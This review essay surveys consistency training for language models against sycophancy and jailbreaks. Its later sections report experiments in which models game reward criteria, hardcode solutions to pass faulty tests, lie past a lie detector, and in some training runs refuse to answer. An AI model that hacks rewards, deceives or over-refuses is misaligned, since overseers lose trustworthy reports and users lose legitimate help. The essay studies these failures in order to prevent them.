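Reusing an old set of responses can save effort, but it raises two problems. One is specification staleness, where the responses were written under outdated guidelines. Irpan and colleagues name the other, capability staleness, where imitating an older, weaker model may reduce a newer model's abilities. Fresh responses from the current model to clean prompts avoid specification staleness, provided that the model follows the current guidelines. The evidence is mixed on whether they also avoid a loss of ability.

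The sycophancy experiment suggests a large benefit from training a model on its own fresh responses. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on the responses that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for Chua's study lowered its accuracy on clean MMLU questions from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it more likely to follow wrong suggestions. When it was trained on its own fresh responses instead, its accuracy was 89.1%.

In the jailbreak experiment, the older responses came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation. A model trained on them blocked fewer attacks than one trained on fresh responses, but it answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts (87.5% compared with 73.1%). Older responses also lowered MMLU accuracy on all three models tested, but by less than two points. Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been old enough to do much harm. Refusals may also be a poor test of capability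 staleness, because a short refusal contains little of the older model's reasoning for the newer one to copy.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

Even a fresh reference goes out of date during training because the model keeps changing. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) replaces the saved text with an ongoing comparison. "On-policy" means that training uses the current model's responses.

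The method starts with two copies of one model. The teacher stays frozen and sees the clean prompt, while the student sees the wrapped prompt and changes during training. At each step, the student writes a response $y$. The teacher writes nothing, but it computes how probable each of the student's tokens would have been after the clean prompt. The signal for token $t$ is the log-ratio

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, w(x)) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

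A positive value means the wrapped prompt made the token more likely than the clean prompt would have, so training makes the token less likely. A negative value has the opposite effect.

Suppose the student is about to name an option in the oil question. With the user's remark in its prompt, it gives B a probability of 0.7 and A 0.3. The teacher, whose prompt omits the remark, gives B 0.1 and A 0.9. If the student writes B, the signal is $\ln(0.7/0.1) \approx 1.95$, which counts against B. If it writes A, the signal is $\ln(0.3/0.9) \approx -1.10$, which counts in favour of A. The average signal, weighted by the student's probabilities, is about 1.03.

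That average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero only when the two are the same. Training on saved clean responses, averaged over many draws, minimises the same kind of divergence with the two distributions swapped. Both methods therefore have the same perfect solution, a student that responds to the wrapped prompt exactly as the original model responds to the clean one. They differ in how they handle the student's errors during training.

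Han and colleagues measured sycophancy in three open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Nvidia's Nemotron-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Before training, the models on average chose the user's wrong suggestion on 15.4% of questions. Fine-tuning on saved clean responses reduced this to 11.2%, and on-policy training reduced it to 8.1%.

The biased reasoning rate is a better measure of the remaining sycophancy because it excludes errors the model would have made without the suggestion. Before on-policy training, Qwen3-8B chose the suggested wrong option on 16.5% of questions, but its biased reasoning rate was only 10.3%, so about six percentage points were ordinary errors. After training, the figures were 8.6% and 2.5%, so the ordinary errors remained at about six points while most of the errors caused by the suggestion were gone.

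### Resistance to attacks and loss of ability

On a fixed set of jailbreaks, fine-tuning and on-policy training did about equally well. Between 32% and 38% of attacks succeeded against the untrained models, and at most about 4% succeeded after either kind of training.

A harder test used an adaptive attacker, a separate model trained against each defended model and allowed up to 40 attempts per request. It succeeded on at least 94% of requests against the untrained models. It succeeded on 16.9%, 12.0% and 0% of requests against the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and on 0%, 1.2% and 0% against the on-policy versions. These figures come from Han and colleagues' detailed results for 83 requests. The averages for the fine-tuned models in their abstract, introduction and discussion contradict these results and one another.

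The perfect score for the fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b is less impressive than it looks, because a model that rarely gives usable answers is also hard to jailbreak. After jailbreak training, the model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 62.6% to 3.5%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers to most questions.

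On-policy training did much less damage to gpt-oss-20b, which still scored 57.6% on GPQA. But "minimal" is a generous description of the degradation in other models. On-policy jailbreak training reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 57.1% to 37.9% on GPQA and from 80.8% to 59.2% on a set of mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B kept its scores in science and mathematics, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 84.3% to 68.4%. Sycophancy training did less damage, and the on-policy version kept gpt-oss-20b within about seven points of its original scores.

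### Why the model's own samples may work better

Fine-tuning on a fixed reference only trains the model to continue from a good beginning. For the oil question, every token in training follows earlier tokens from the clean response. In use, the model continues from its own words, which might include "the user seems confident about B". No reference contains a sentence like that, so the training gives no direct guidance on what should come next. On-policy training covers such cases because the student generates the sentence itself and the teacher, whose prompt leaves out the user's remark, gives it a low probability.

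An example from Han and colleagues shows that the error can come at the final step of otherwise good reasoning. They asked Qwen3-8B which of four factors increases the risk of lung cancer and added that a leading expert favoured one of the wrong options. The fine-tuned version recalled the relevant medical trial and identified the right answer, but then chose the expert's option. The on-policy version chose the right answer. The researchers picked this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

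Training on fixed text also teaches the model details that do not matter. The clean response to the oil question might begin with "Typically" when "Usually" would do just as well, but fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact word in the reference. With few examples and repeated passes over them, a model may memorise phrases instead of learning to ignore the remark. In on-policy training, the signal is zero wherever the student and teacher already agree, so there is less pressure to change harmless habits. This difference could explain why models trained on-policy resist new attacks better and lose less ability.

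The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the two kinds of training differed in other ways. In the jailbreak runs, Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for fine-tuning than for on-policy training. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and a high one can damage a model no matter where the training text came from. On-policy training also used up to eight responses per prompt at each step, while fine-tuning used one saved response. A fairer test would match these settings or tune each method separately.

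On-policy training can reinforce only what the student writes. If the student almost never refuses a wrapped prompt, there are few refusals to reinforce, and training must mainly make other responses less likely. On-policy training is also slower. The three on-policy sycophancy runs took about 48 hours in total, while six fine-tuning runs took about two and a half hours, including the time to generate the references. Like the other methods, it also depends on the model responding well to the clean prompt. Han and colleagues note that the training signal gets worse if no available prompt makes the teacher behave well, which also limits their separate experiment with safety warnings.

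### Four methods on five models

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested clean responses and activations more widely as targets and added two more internal targets. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. One new method matches activity in the feed-forward step, and the other matches the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

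The researchers averaged their main results over two Gemma 3 models, two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The sycophancy columns show the biased reasoning rate after training divided by the rate before, so 1 means no change and 0 means the cue no longer has an effect.

| What training matches | Sycophancy ratio, held-out set | Sycophancy ratio, MMLU | ClearHarm attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
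| No training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 35% |
| Clean responses | 0.78 | 0.95 | 36% |
| Residual-stream activations | 0.04 | 0.03 | unclear |
| Feed-forward activity | 0.19 | 0.10 | 37% |
| Attention weights | 0.02 | 0.09 | 27% |

The last column has a gap because the paper reports a jailbreak result for residual-stream activations in one place but says in another that nobody ran that test.

Internal targets almost eliminated the effect of suggestions on these multiple-choice questions, while copying clean responses barely reduced it. The improvement was much smaller on another test, where the user states views on subjects such as politics or philosophy and the model can agree or disagree. A model that wasn't sycophantic would agree about half the time. The untrained models agreed on 90% of questions, and the trained models agreed on 78% to 84%, depending on the method.

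Gautam and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with those of Irpan and colleagues, who found that responses and activations worked about equally well against sycophancy and that responses worked much better against jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues reported that training Gemma 3 27B on clean responses cut successful ClearHarm attacks from 76.4% to 11.0%. Gautam and colleagues filtered their data by the same rule but found a slight rise for the same model, from 49% to 51%.

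Differences in training may explain some of this. Gautam and colleagues had only 164 harmful requests left for that model after filtering, and they trained a small set of added weights for 500 steps. Irpan and colleagues updated the model's own attention weights and tried several learning rates for each method. The two groups also used training prompts from different collections. Neither ranking of the methods should count as settled until someone varies these choices one at a time.

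Training can also affect behaviour it did not target. On Gemma 3 27B, jailbreak training with clean responses reduced the sycophancy ratio to 0.42, even though it did not reduce jailbreaks. Sycophancy training on feed-forward activity made the model's replies sound more distressed when a user kept rejecting its answers to maths puzzles, raising the average distress score from 4.50 to 5.91 on a ten-point scale. Gautam and colleagues report that training the model to stay calm in such conversations raised the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 49% to 87%. However, their appendix gives the same two numbers as refusal rates, which would make the change a large improvement in safety.

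Training on calm clean responses solved the distress problem, cutting the distress score to 0.54, while all three internal methods made the distress worse. An internal method needs matching positions in the two prompts, and a conversation with 20 rejected answers contains long stretches of text with no counterpart in the original question. Copying a response doesn't require matching positions, because the developer only has to know what the model would have written if the user hadn't objected.

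## When should the answers to the two prompts differ?

Consistency training pushes a model to give the same answer with or without some extra words in the prompt. The answer should stay the same when the extra words are a remark like "I think the answer is B", but many additions should change it. If a parent asks whether honey will soothe a cough and mentions that the child is eight months old, the model should advise against it. A model that had learned to ignore the age would answer as if the child were an adult. *PA-CoT* (2026), which describes a system for personalised nutrition advice, gives honey for an infant under one as an example of a food that is toxic or lethal to a particular patient.

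### Additions that matter

The answers can reasonably differ when the user supplies evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two conversations in which the model changes its answer, but only the second user gives it a reason to. In the first, the model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, then changes its answer to poet when the user asks "are you sure?" In the second, the model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then changes its answer to Bruch when the user supplies a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto.

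Facts about the user can matter even when they are not about the subject of the question. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) treats the question of how long a person can go without eating as unsafe to answer only for someone with an eating disorder. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) reports a conversation from Nigeria in which ChatGPT recommended only common, healthy foods. Its advice fell from a safety score of 7 to 1, the minimum, when the rating accounted for the user's health profile.

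A stated purpose can change the task. Suppose a teacher asks the oil question and adds, "Make the best case for B, so my students can look for the flaw." The clean response, an argument for A, is still true but isn't what the teacher asked for.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that whether a model should change its answer depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the user turns out to be right, since credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless guess can be correct. Grading against an answer key doesn't distinguish a user's lucky guess from a reasoned correction, and rewarding a model for accepting lucky guesses may just teach it to agree. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training examples in which users supply correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirms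 them. A model trained on these examples also confirms wrong answers.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave a formal definition of an answer that stays the same. Let $Z$ be something that should not influence a prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been with $Z$ set to $z$ and everything else left alone. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

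$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

For the oil question, $Z$ is the option that the user suggests and $f(X)$ is the option that the model chooses. A developer can check this equation by running the prompt with each suggestion. Veitch and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the developer has existing reviews but no alternative versions of them. The developer can then check only for statistical patterns that an invariant predictor must show, and the right pattern depends on the causal structure of the data.

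Suppose the task is to predict a film's star rating from a review, ignoring the film's genre. Here the label causes the text, because the reviewer forms an opinion and then writes the review. Suppose also that the data include only films with at least 100 reviews, and that only excellent horror films attract that many. A perfect predictor will then give horror films higher ratings on average, so a rule that demanded equal averages across genres would penalise it for being right. The comparison has to be between films with the same rating:

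$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

where $Y$ is the true label.

Now suppose the task is to predict how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, ignoring whether the review is positive. This time the text causes the label, because people read the review and then vote. If people who buy books write warmer reviews and also vote more generously, positive reviews will get more votes for reasons unrelated to their quality. An invariant predictor should give positive and negative reviews the same average score, $f(X) \perp Z$. Comparing only reviews with equal votes would be misleading, because some positive reviews got their votes from generous readers, so negative reviews with as many votes would tend to be better written.

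Veitch and colleagues enforced each pattern by adding a penalty to the training loss. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal in reviews where the label causes the text. Reversing the signal flipped 1.4% of predictions with the matching penalty and, at best, 2.8% with the other penalty. On real reviews with the same causal direction, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty at all.

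A developer working from chat logs has to make the same choice. Knowledgeable users suggest an answer because it is right, so a good model will agree with them more often than chance. Penalising all agreement would therefore penalise correct answers. Chua's team avoided this problem by choosing the suggested option at random, but a model trained that way may also learn that suggestions never carry information.

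How much information is lost by ignoring a user's suggestion depends on how often users are right. Suppose a question has two options, the model gives A a probability of 60%, and the user suggests B. If such users are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, Bayes' rule gives odds for B of 0.4 × 0.8 to 0.6 × 0.2, or a probability of about 73%. If they are right only half the time, the probability of B stays at 40%. B becomes the better answer once users' accuracy exceeds 60%, the model's confidence in A, but an invariant model chooses A regardless of their accuracy.

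The definition doesn't help anyone choose $Z$. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst has to judge whether a dependence is spurious for a particular use. They also show that an invariant predictor can discard information that would be useful everywhere. For instance, an enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, which makes the review more helpful, but a predictor invariant to enthusiasm can't use that detail.

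### Small edits that change the label

Researchers had already built pairs of texts that should receive different answers, though for classifiers rather than chatbots. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa. The edited review had to match its new label and stay coherent, with no unnecessary changes. One worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" and three stars with eight. The resulting collection is called counterfactually augmented data. Workers usually left words about the film's genre unchanged, so those words appear equally often with both labels and don't help a classifier predict the label.

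A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of edited ones. When trained on both kinds, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edited reviews. The 92.0% is partly due to the network learning the workers' editing habits, since a network trained only on edited reviews scored 89.1% on edited reviews and 62.5% on originals.

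Later results were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested the idea on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The edited examples helped models handle new kinds of text, but no more than a similar number of ordinary examples did.

Joshi and He (2021) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a picture caption says that two children are eating pizza. "The two children are eating" follows from the caption, and an editor can reverse the label by changing "eating" to "drinking". In that pair the word "two" appears with both labels, so a model learns to ignore it, as it does a film's genre. The model then fails when an edit changes "two" to "three". Joshi and He proved that,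 in a simplified linear model, editing only some of the relevant features can be worse than editing none. With their settings, this happens when the edited features account for less than about 77% of the relevant signal.

They found the same problem in real data. A model trained on examples that workers had edited by inserting words scored 79.3% on new insertions but only 55.0% on edits involving negation, where a model trained on ordinary examples scored 69.3%. Training on examples with replaced phrases, a much broader category, carried over better to other edits. Using more types of edit also raised accuracy on a different inference dataset, even though the training set stayed the same size.

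Prompt pairs could fail in the same way. If every legitimate correction in training begins with "Here is a reference note", a model may learn to accept corrections that begin with that phrase and still ignore a user who explains the same evidence in ordinary words.

### Overcorrection

A model trained only to resist wrong suggestions may stop accepting right ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested this with trivia questions. Two language models discussed each question, and at every turn the researchers generated several alternative replies under different instructions, such as to argue from logic or resist persuasion. Each reply earned points for giving a correct answer and for leading to correct answers later. When two alternative replies gave different answers, the researchers paired them for training and marked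 the one with more points as preferred, so the preferred reply resisted persuasion in some pairs and accepted it in others.

The researchers trained some copies only on the pairs that rewarded resistance, and others on an equal mix. The table shows how often each model ended with the right answer when the other speaker was wrong and when they were right.

| Model | Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right correction |
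|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Some of the 70B model's resist-only runs produced a model that refused to answer questions, so stubbornness explains only part of its drop to 13.7%. The smaller models show the trade-off more clearly.

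Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what made the balanced 8B model change its answer. The probabilities that the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its decision about 96% of the time. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Comparing plausibility works for trivia that the model has partly learned, but it may not help a user who brings true and surprising evidence.

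In a study by Ma and colleagues, after a model gave its first answer, the user either insisted on a wrong answer without evidence or gave it a note with evidence for the right one. Training Llama-3.1-8B to withstand the pressure made it 32.9 percentage points less likely to abandon a right answer on a fact-checking dataset, but also 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown the evidence.

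Across three models and four datasets, the training always reduced yielding, but in nine of the 12 combinations it also reduced updating on at least one version of the evidence. Some of those losses were only a few points, and Llama-3.1-8B improved in both respects on one set of questions about obscure facts. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the training did not reduce yielding. Training on both kinds of example helped, but in seven of 16 combinations it still did not improve both behaviours together.

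The trade-off also appears in recent commercial models. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a position when the user endorsed it and when a credible source did. Half of the endorsed positions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the credible source 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the source 98% of the time. Opus looks far less sycophantic on the user figures alone, but neither pattern is ideal, since Opus rarely adopts a position from either and Sonnet accepts almost anything from a source that sounds reliable. System prompts that warned against sycophancy towards the user also made the models less willing to follow the source, which the prompts didn't mention.

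Sycophancy and useful updating may depend on some of the same parts of the model. When Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, several kinds of useful updating also weakened. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons most involved in each behaviour on one dataset and found that the two sets had between 32 and 45 neurons in common.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, argues that short replies exaggerate the conflict. Lee let small models answer a multiple-choice question, objected with "Are you sure?", and varied how much they could write before answering again. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. If $a$ is the model's initial accuracy, $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ the share of right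 answers it abandons, the objection changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1 - a)c - ak$$

Qwen3-4B started at 66.0% accuracy, so the longer replies raise its accuracy by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 5.7 percentage points. The same result would count as a failure on a sycophancy test that measured only abandoned answers. Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters and faced an objection that gave no reasons, so the finding may not hold for larger models or for users who give reasons.

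### Mixing the two kinds of pair

These results favour training sets that mix pairs whose answers should agree with pairs whose answers should differ. In the sycophancy pairs that Irpan and colleagues used, the user always preferred a wrong option, so the model saw no cases where it should listen to the user. For the oil question, a mixed set might include the following.

| What the user adds | What should change | Possible reference |
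|---|---|---|
| "I think the answer is B." | At most a polite acknowledgement | The clean response |
| "I'm ten years old." | The explanation, but not the choice | A simpler argument for A |
| A soil survey that supports B | The choice, if the survey is relevant and sound | A response that an ecologist has checked against the survey |
| "Make the best case for B for my class." | The whole response | An argument for B, labelled as an exercise |

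The clean response can serve as the full reference only in the first row. For the other rows, somebody has to supply knowledge or another source of good answers, so these pairs take more work to produce. This may explain why some mixtures consist mostly of resistance examples. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of models that process audio, used 3,750 examples aimed at resisting misleading feedback and 1,250 aimed at using correct feedback.

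The mixture also needs variety within each group. Ma and colleagues' notes always supported the correct answer, so a model trained on them could do well by following every note. Adding irrelevant notes and notes from unreliable sources would remove that shortcut. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which user pressure and contextual information in the same prompt support different answers. The test records whether the model keeps its original answer, follows the user or follows the information, which distinguishes a model that resists pressure but uses the information from one that never changes its answer.

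*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) scores both kinds of question in a different setting, the treatment of social groups. Each of its benchmarks has 1,000 questions on which a model should treat groups differently and 1,000 on which it shouldn't. The first score is the share of the first 1,000 on which the model identifies the right difference. The second is how often a difference exists when the model claims one. A model that treats all groups alike would get zero on the first score. A model that claims a difference on every question, and always picks the right group when there is one, would get 1 on the first score but only 0.5 on the second.

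Someone still has to decide which questions should get different answers. For one benchmark, researchers collected 66 scenarios by hand from the forms of discrimination that American law permits. For medical advice, a clinician can say which conditions matter. Other cases depend on values. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* classifies "What's the best way to start a fire quickly?" as unsafe for someone convicted of arson. A developer who accepts that label will train the model to answer differently when a user mentions such a conviction. Another developer might reasonably train it to give the same answer, because people with criminal records also have ordinary reasons to light fires.

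## What can serve as the reference when the clean prompt also gets a bad answer?

When a model chooses B on the oil question even without the user's remark, the developer needs another prompt that gets a good answer. That prompt might add a textbook passage or a criticism of the model's first attempt. The developer samples a response to it and trains the model to give that response to a different prompt, usually one without the addition.

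Let $s(x)$ be the prompt for sampling and $t(x)$ the prompt for training. The simplest version minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid t(x)), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid s(x))$$

Training on clean responses is the case where $s(x) = x$ and $t(x) = w(x)$. The following methods make other choices.

| Method | Prompt for sampling | Prompt for training | Filter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
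| Context distillation | Request plus helpful instructions or examples | Request alone | Optional | Match next-token probabilities, or fine-tune on samples |
| Critique and revision | Request, first draft and criticism of the draft | Request alone | Optional | Fine-tune on the revision |
| Teacher with a safety fact | Request alone | Request alone, while a teacher that also sees the fact scores the response | None | Token-by-token comparison with the teacher |
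| PragReST | Question plus a reasoning script | Question alone | Keep answers judged correct | Fine-tune, then reinforcement learning |
| Recontextualisation | Request, often with an instruction against misbehaviour | Request with a more permissive instruction | Selection by reward, in some versions | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning |

These methods don't require the model to answer the clean prompt well, only to answer well with help. But the response must also make sense once the help is removed from the prompt. If the model writes "as the passage above explains" and the developer then deletes the passage, training will teach the model to cite a text the user never supplied.

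### Context distillation and revision

Researchers at Anthropic introduced context distillation in 2021. A long prompt of sample conversations could make a plain language model behave like a helpful, honest assistant, but it took up room in every conversation. They trained the model to produce, without that prompt, the next-token probabilities it had produced with it. With $c$ for the added context, the loss is

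$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Other researchers later used the same idea to improve reasoning. It is also part of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method from 2024, in which a model writes responses with safety guidelines in its prompt and then trains on them without the guidelines.

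Critique and revision comes from Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The model revises its own draft by responding to a longer prompt that contains the request, the draft and a criticism of the draft.

The method works when a model can detect a fault that it failed to avoid. For example, a model that has complied with a rude request may well identify the problem when given a relevant principle. But if the fault is a factual error that the model consistently makes, such as the claim that decomposing oil feeds plants on balance, repeated revision will probably leave it in place.

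### A teacher that sees the safety fact

Models sometimes have learned a safety fact but don't mention it when it matters. Han and colleagues tried to correct this with their on-policy method, in which a frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher and scores the student's own responses. In one of their examples, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old child. The student's input contains only this request. The teacher's input also includes a system prompt with the fact that children under 24 months should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and instructions to answer helpfully, include the safety information and not refuse to engage.

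The questions came from SAGE-Eval, a benchmark built from 104 safety facts. Han and colleagues trained three models on 5,616 prompts and tested them on 5,681 prompts about other subjects. A model's score is the fraction of facts for which its pass rate on the related prompts reached a threshold, averaged over a range of thresholds.

On-policy training scored higher than fine-tuning on the teacher's saved responses for two of the models and about the same for the third, although the paper's introduction claims an advantage on all three. In the tomato example, the fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B gave a recipe in which the tomatoes could stay whole. The on-policy version declined to recommend one and explained the choking risk.

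Han and colleagues used a second set of harmless questions to test for over-refusal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on this set fell from 0.89 to 0.81 after on-policy training, which they attribute to refusals on a few facts. The other two models stayed at or above their original scores.

Because the test covered different subjects, the students could not have learned the relevant facts from the teacher's training prompts. They probably learned to bring up facts they already knew. But the teacher's system prompt contained both a fact and an instruction to mention safety concerns, and the instruction alone might have taught the same habit. A control in which the teacher gets only the instruction would show how much the fact contributes.

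### A script for interpreting what people mean

In *PragReST*, the context added to the sampling prompt is a script for reasoning instead of a fact. Suppose someone asks whether a film was good and a friend replies, "The costumes were nice." The listener can infer that the friend would have said yes if they had liked the film. The script guides the model through this kind of comparison.

The researchers used the same model at every stage. In the Qwen3-14B run, the model wrote 6,000 practice questions with reference answers, and the researchers kept the half that it most confidently judged to be sound. The model then answered these questions with the script and a description of the relevant kind of implied meaning in its prompt. The researchers kept 2,816 responses whose final answers the model judged correct against the reference answers. They then removed the script and the description from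 the prompts, fine-tuned the model on 2,759 of these responses, and used reinforcement learning with the same judge supplying most of the reward.

The judge agreed with human reviewers on 80 of 100 examples, so some wrong answers probably passed the filter. The model also generated the reference answers, so the same misunderstanding could appear in both the reference and the response.

Practice at interpreting implied meanings might help even without the script. To check this, the researchers repeated the whole procedure with a general instruction to reason about what the speaker meant. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy after both stages of training. PragMega covers many kinds of implied meaning, Ludwig tests whether an indirect reply means yes or no, and MetoQA tests expressions such as "the crown" for a monarch.

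| Training | PragMega | Ludwig | MetoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| General instruction | 84.6% | 84.3% | 76.2% |
| Counterfactual script | 85.8% | 86.5% | 80.3% |

On average, training with the general instruction raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points and training with the script raised it by 5.5, so more than half of the improvement did not require the counterfactual script. The script's extra benefit was clearest on MetoQA. On PragMega it was 1.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance because each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

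### Recontextualisation

A training signal sometimes rewards a model for behaving badly even though the model is able to behave well. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. Exploiting a flawed measure like this is called reward hacking. Fixing the measure may be expensive, or nobody may know how.

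Recontextualisation changes the prompts but not the reward. To discourage lying, the developer might sample responses with "be honest to the user" in the prompt, score them as usual, and then replace that instruction with "lie to the user" before updating the model. Either prompt can be neutral, as long as the training prompt is more permissive than the sampling prompt.

If the reward mistakenly favours a lie, the update makes the model more likely to lie when told to lie, which should do less harm than making it more likely to lie when told to be honest. If the reward favours an honest response, the update makes the model more likely to be honest even when the prompt invites a lie.

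An honest response is a strange reference for a prompt that requests a lie. The developer mainly cares about ordinary prompts with no instruction about lying, which may never appear in training. Recontextualisation therefore relies on honesty carrying over to those prompts.

The method's developers tested it on GPT-4.1-mini, using tasks with criteria that were easy to game, such as keyword counts. They sampled 50 responses to each task and fine-tuned the model on the one that best met the criterion. When they used the same prompt for sampling and training, as in ordinary training, the model gamed the criteria more afterwards. When they sampled with an instruction against gaming and trained with one encouraging it, the average gaming score fell slightly, by about 0.3 on a ten-point scale.

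In a programming experiment, each problem came with three tests, and the first was always wrong. Ordinary training raised the share of cheating solutions to as much as 33%. In the best recontextualised version, the model generated solutions with an instruction to write general ones, and was trained on them with an instruction to do anything to pass the tests. About 11% of its solutions cheated, and more than 53% were correct.

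The difference was larger in an experiment on deception with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A lie detector caught only 70% of lies, and an undetected lie received a higher reward than the truth. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased the rate of deception by up to 48.6 percentage points. Sampling responses with an instruction to be honest, then training on them with a neutral prompt, reduced it by 1.7 points. This method is context distillation with a reward added.

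The developers later found that part of the benefit in the deception experiment came from a side effect of the training algorithm. The algorithm compares a response's probability during training with its probability when sampled, and limits updates when the ratio is far from 1. Changing the prompt shifted many ratios outside the permitted range, so many responses had no effect on the model and it had less opportunity to learn to lie. Random instructions in the training prompt worked about as well as the intended ones.

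Given this result, experiments should include a control that changes the prompt by a similar amount but has an irrelevant meaning. The developers now recommend calculating the ratio differently. They still hold that the meaning of the prompts matters, and irrelevant training prompts did not help in the gaming experiment.

The method also has drawbacks. When the developers improved the lie detector so that it caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualised training reduced it only to 6.0%. They also found that models became somewhat worse at following instructions, which is a predictable risk of training a model to answer honestly when a prompt tells it to lie.

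### Traces of the sampling prompt

The main objection to all these methods is that a response can carry traces of the prompt that produced it, which a filter may not remove. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment that reverses the order of the prompts in recontextualisation. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests shown was incorrect, and a system prompt that encouraged it to pass them all, even by writing special cases. Under this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks.

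The researchers then built a training set without any hacks. They sampled ten responses to each problem, selected for honest solutions, and removed the remaining hacks with the help of a model acting as judge. This left 146 examples. They deleted the system prompt that encouraged hacking from these examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers trained on the responses but kept the system prompt, hacking fell. The increase therefore depended on presenting the responses as answers to an innocent prompt.

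A likely explanation is that the filter checked only the final code, while fine-tuning also trained the model on the reasoning before it. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. One problem was to find the smallest of three numbers, and one of its tests had the wrong expected result. The model considered a workaround for that test before writing a correct function. Training on this example without the system prompt teaches a model to think about workarounds when nobody has suggested them.

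Another possible explanation was subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to them, mainly when both started from the same base model. To test for this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often from the start. But every model hacked more after training without the system prompt than after training with it. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't fully explain the effect, though it may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini.

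Readers raised several objections, including that the judge might have missed some hacks. The researchers answered that they had checked many examples by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge.

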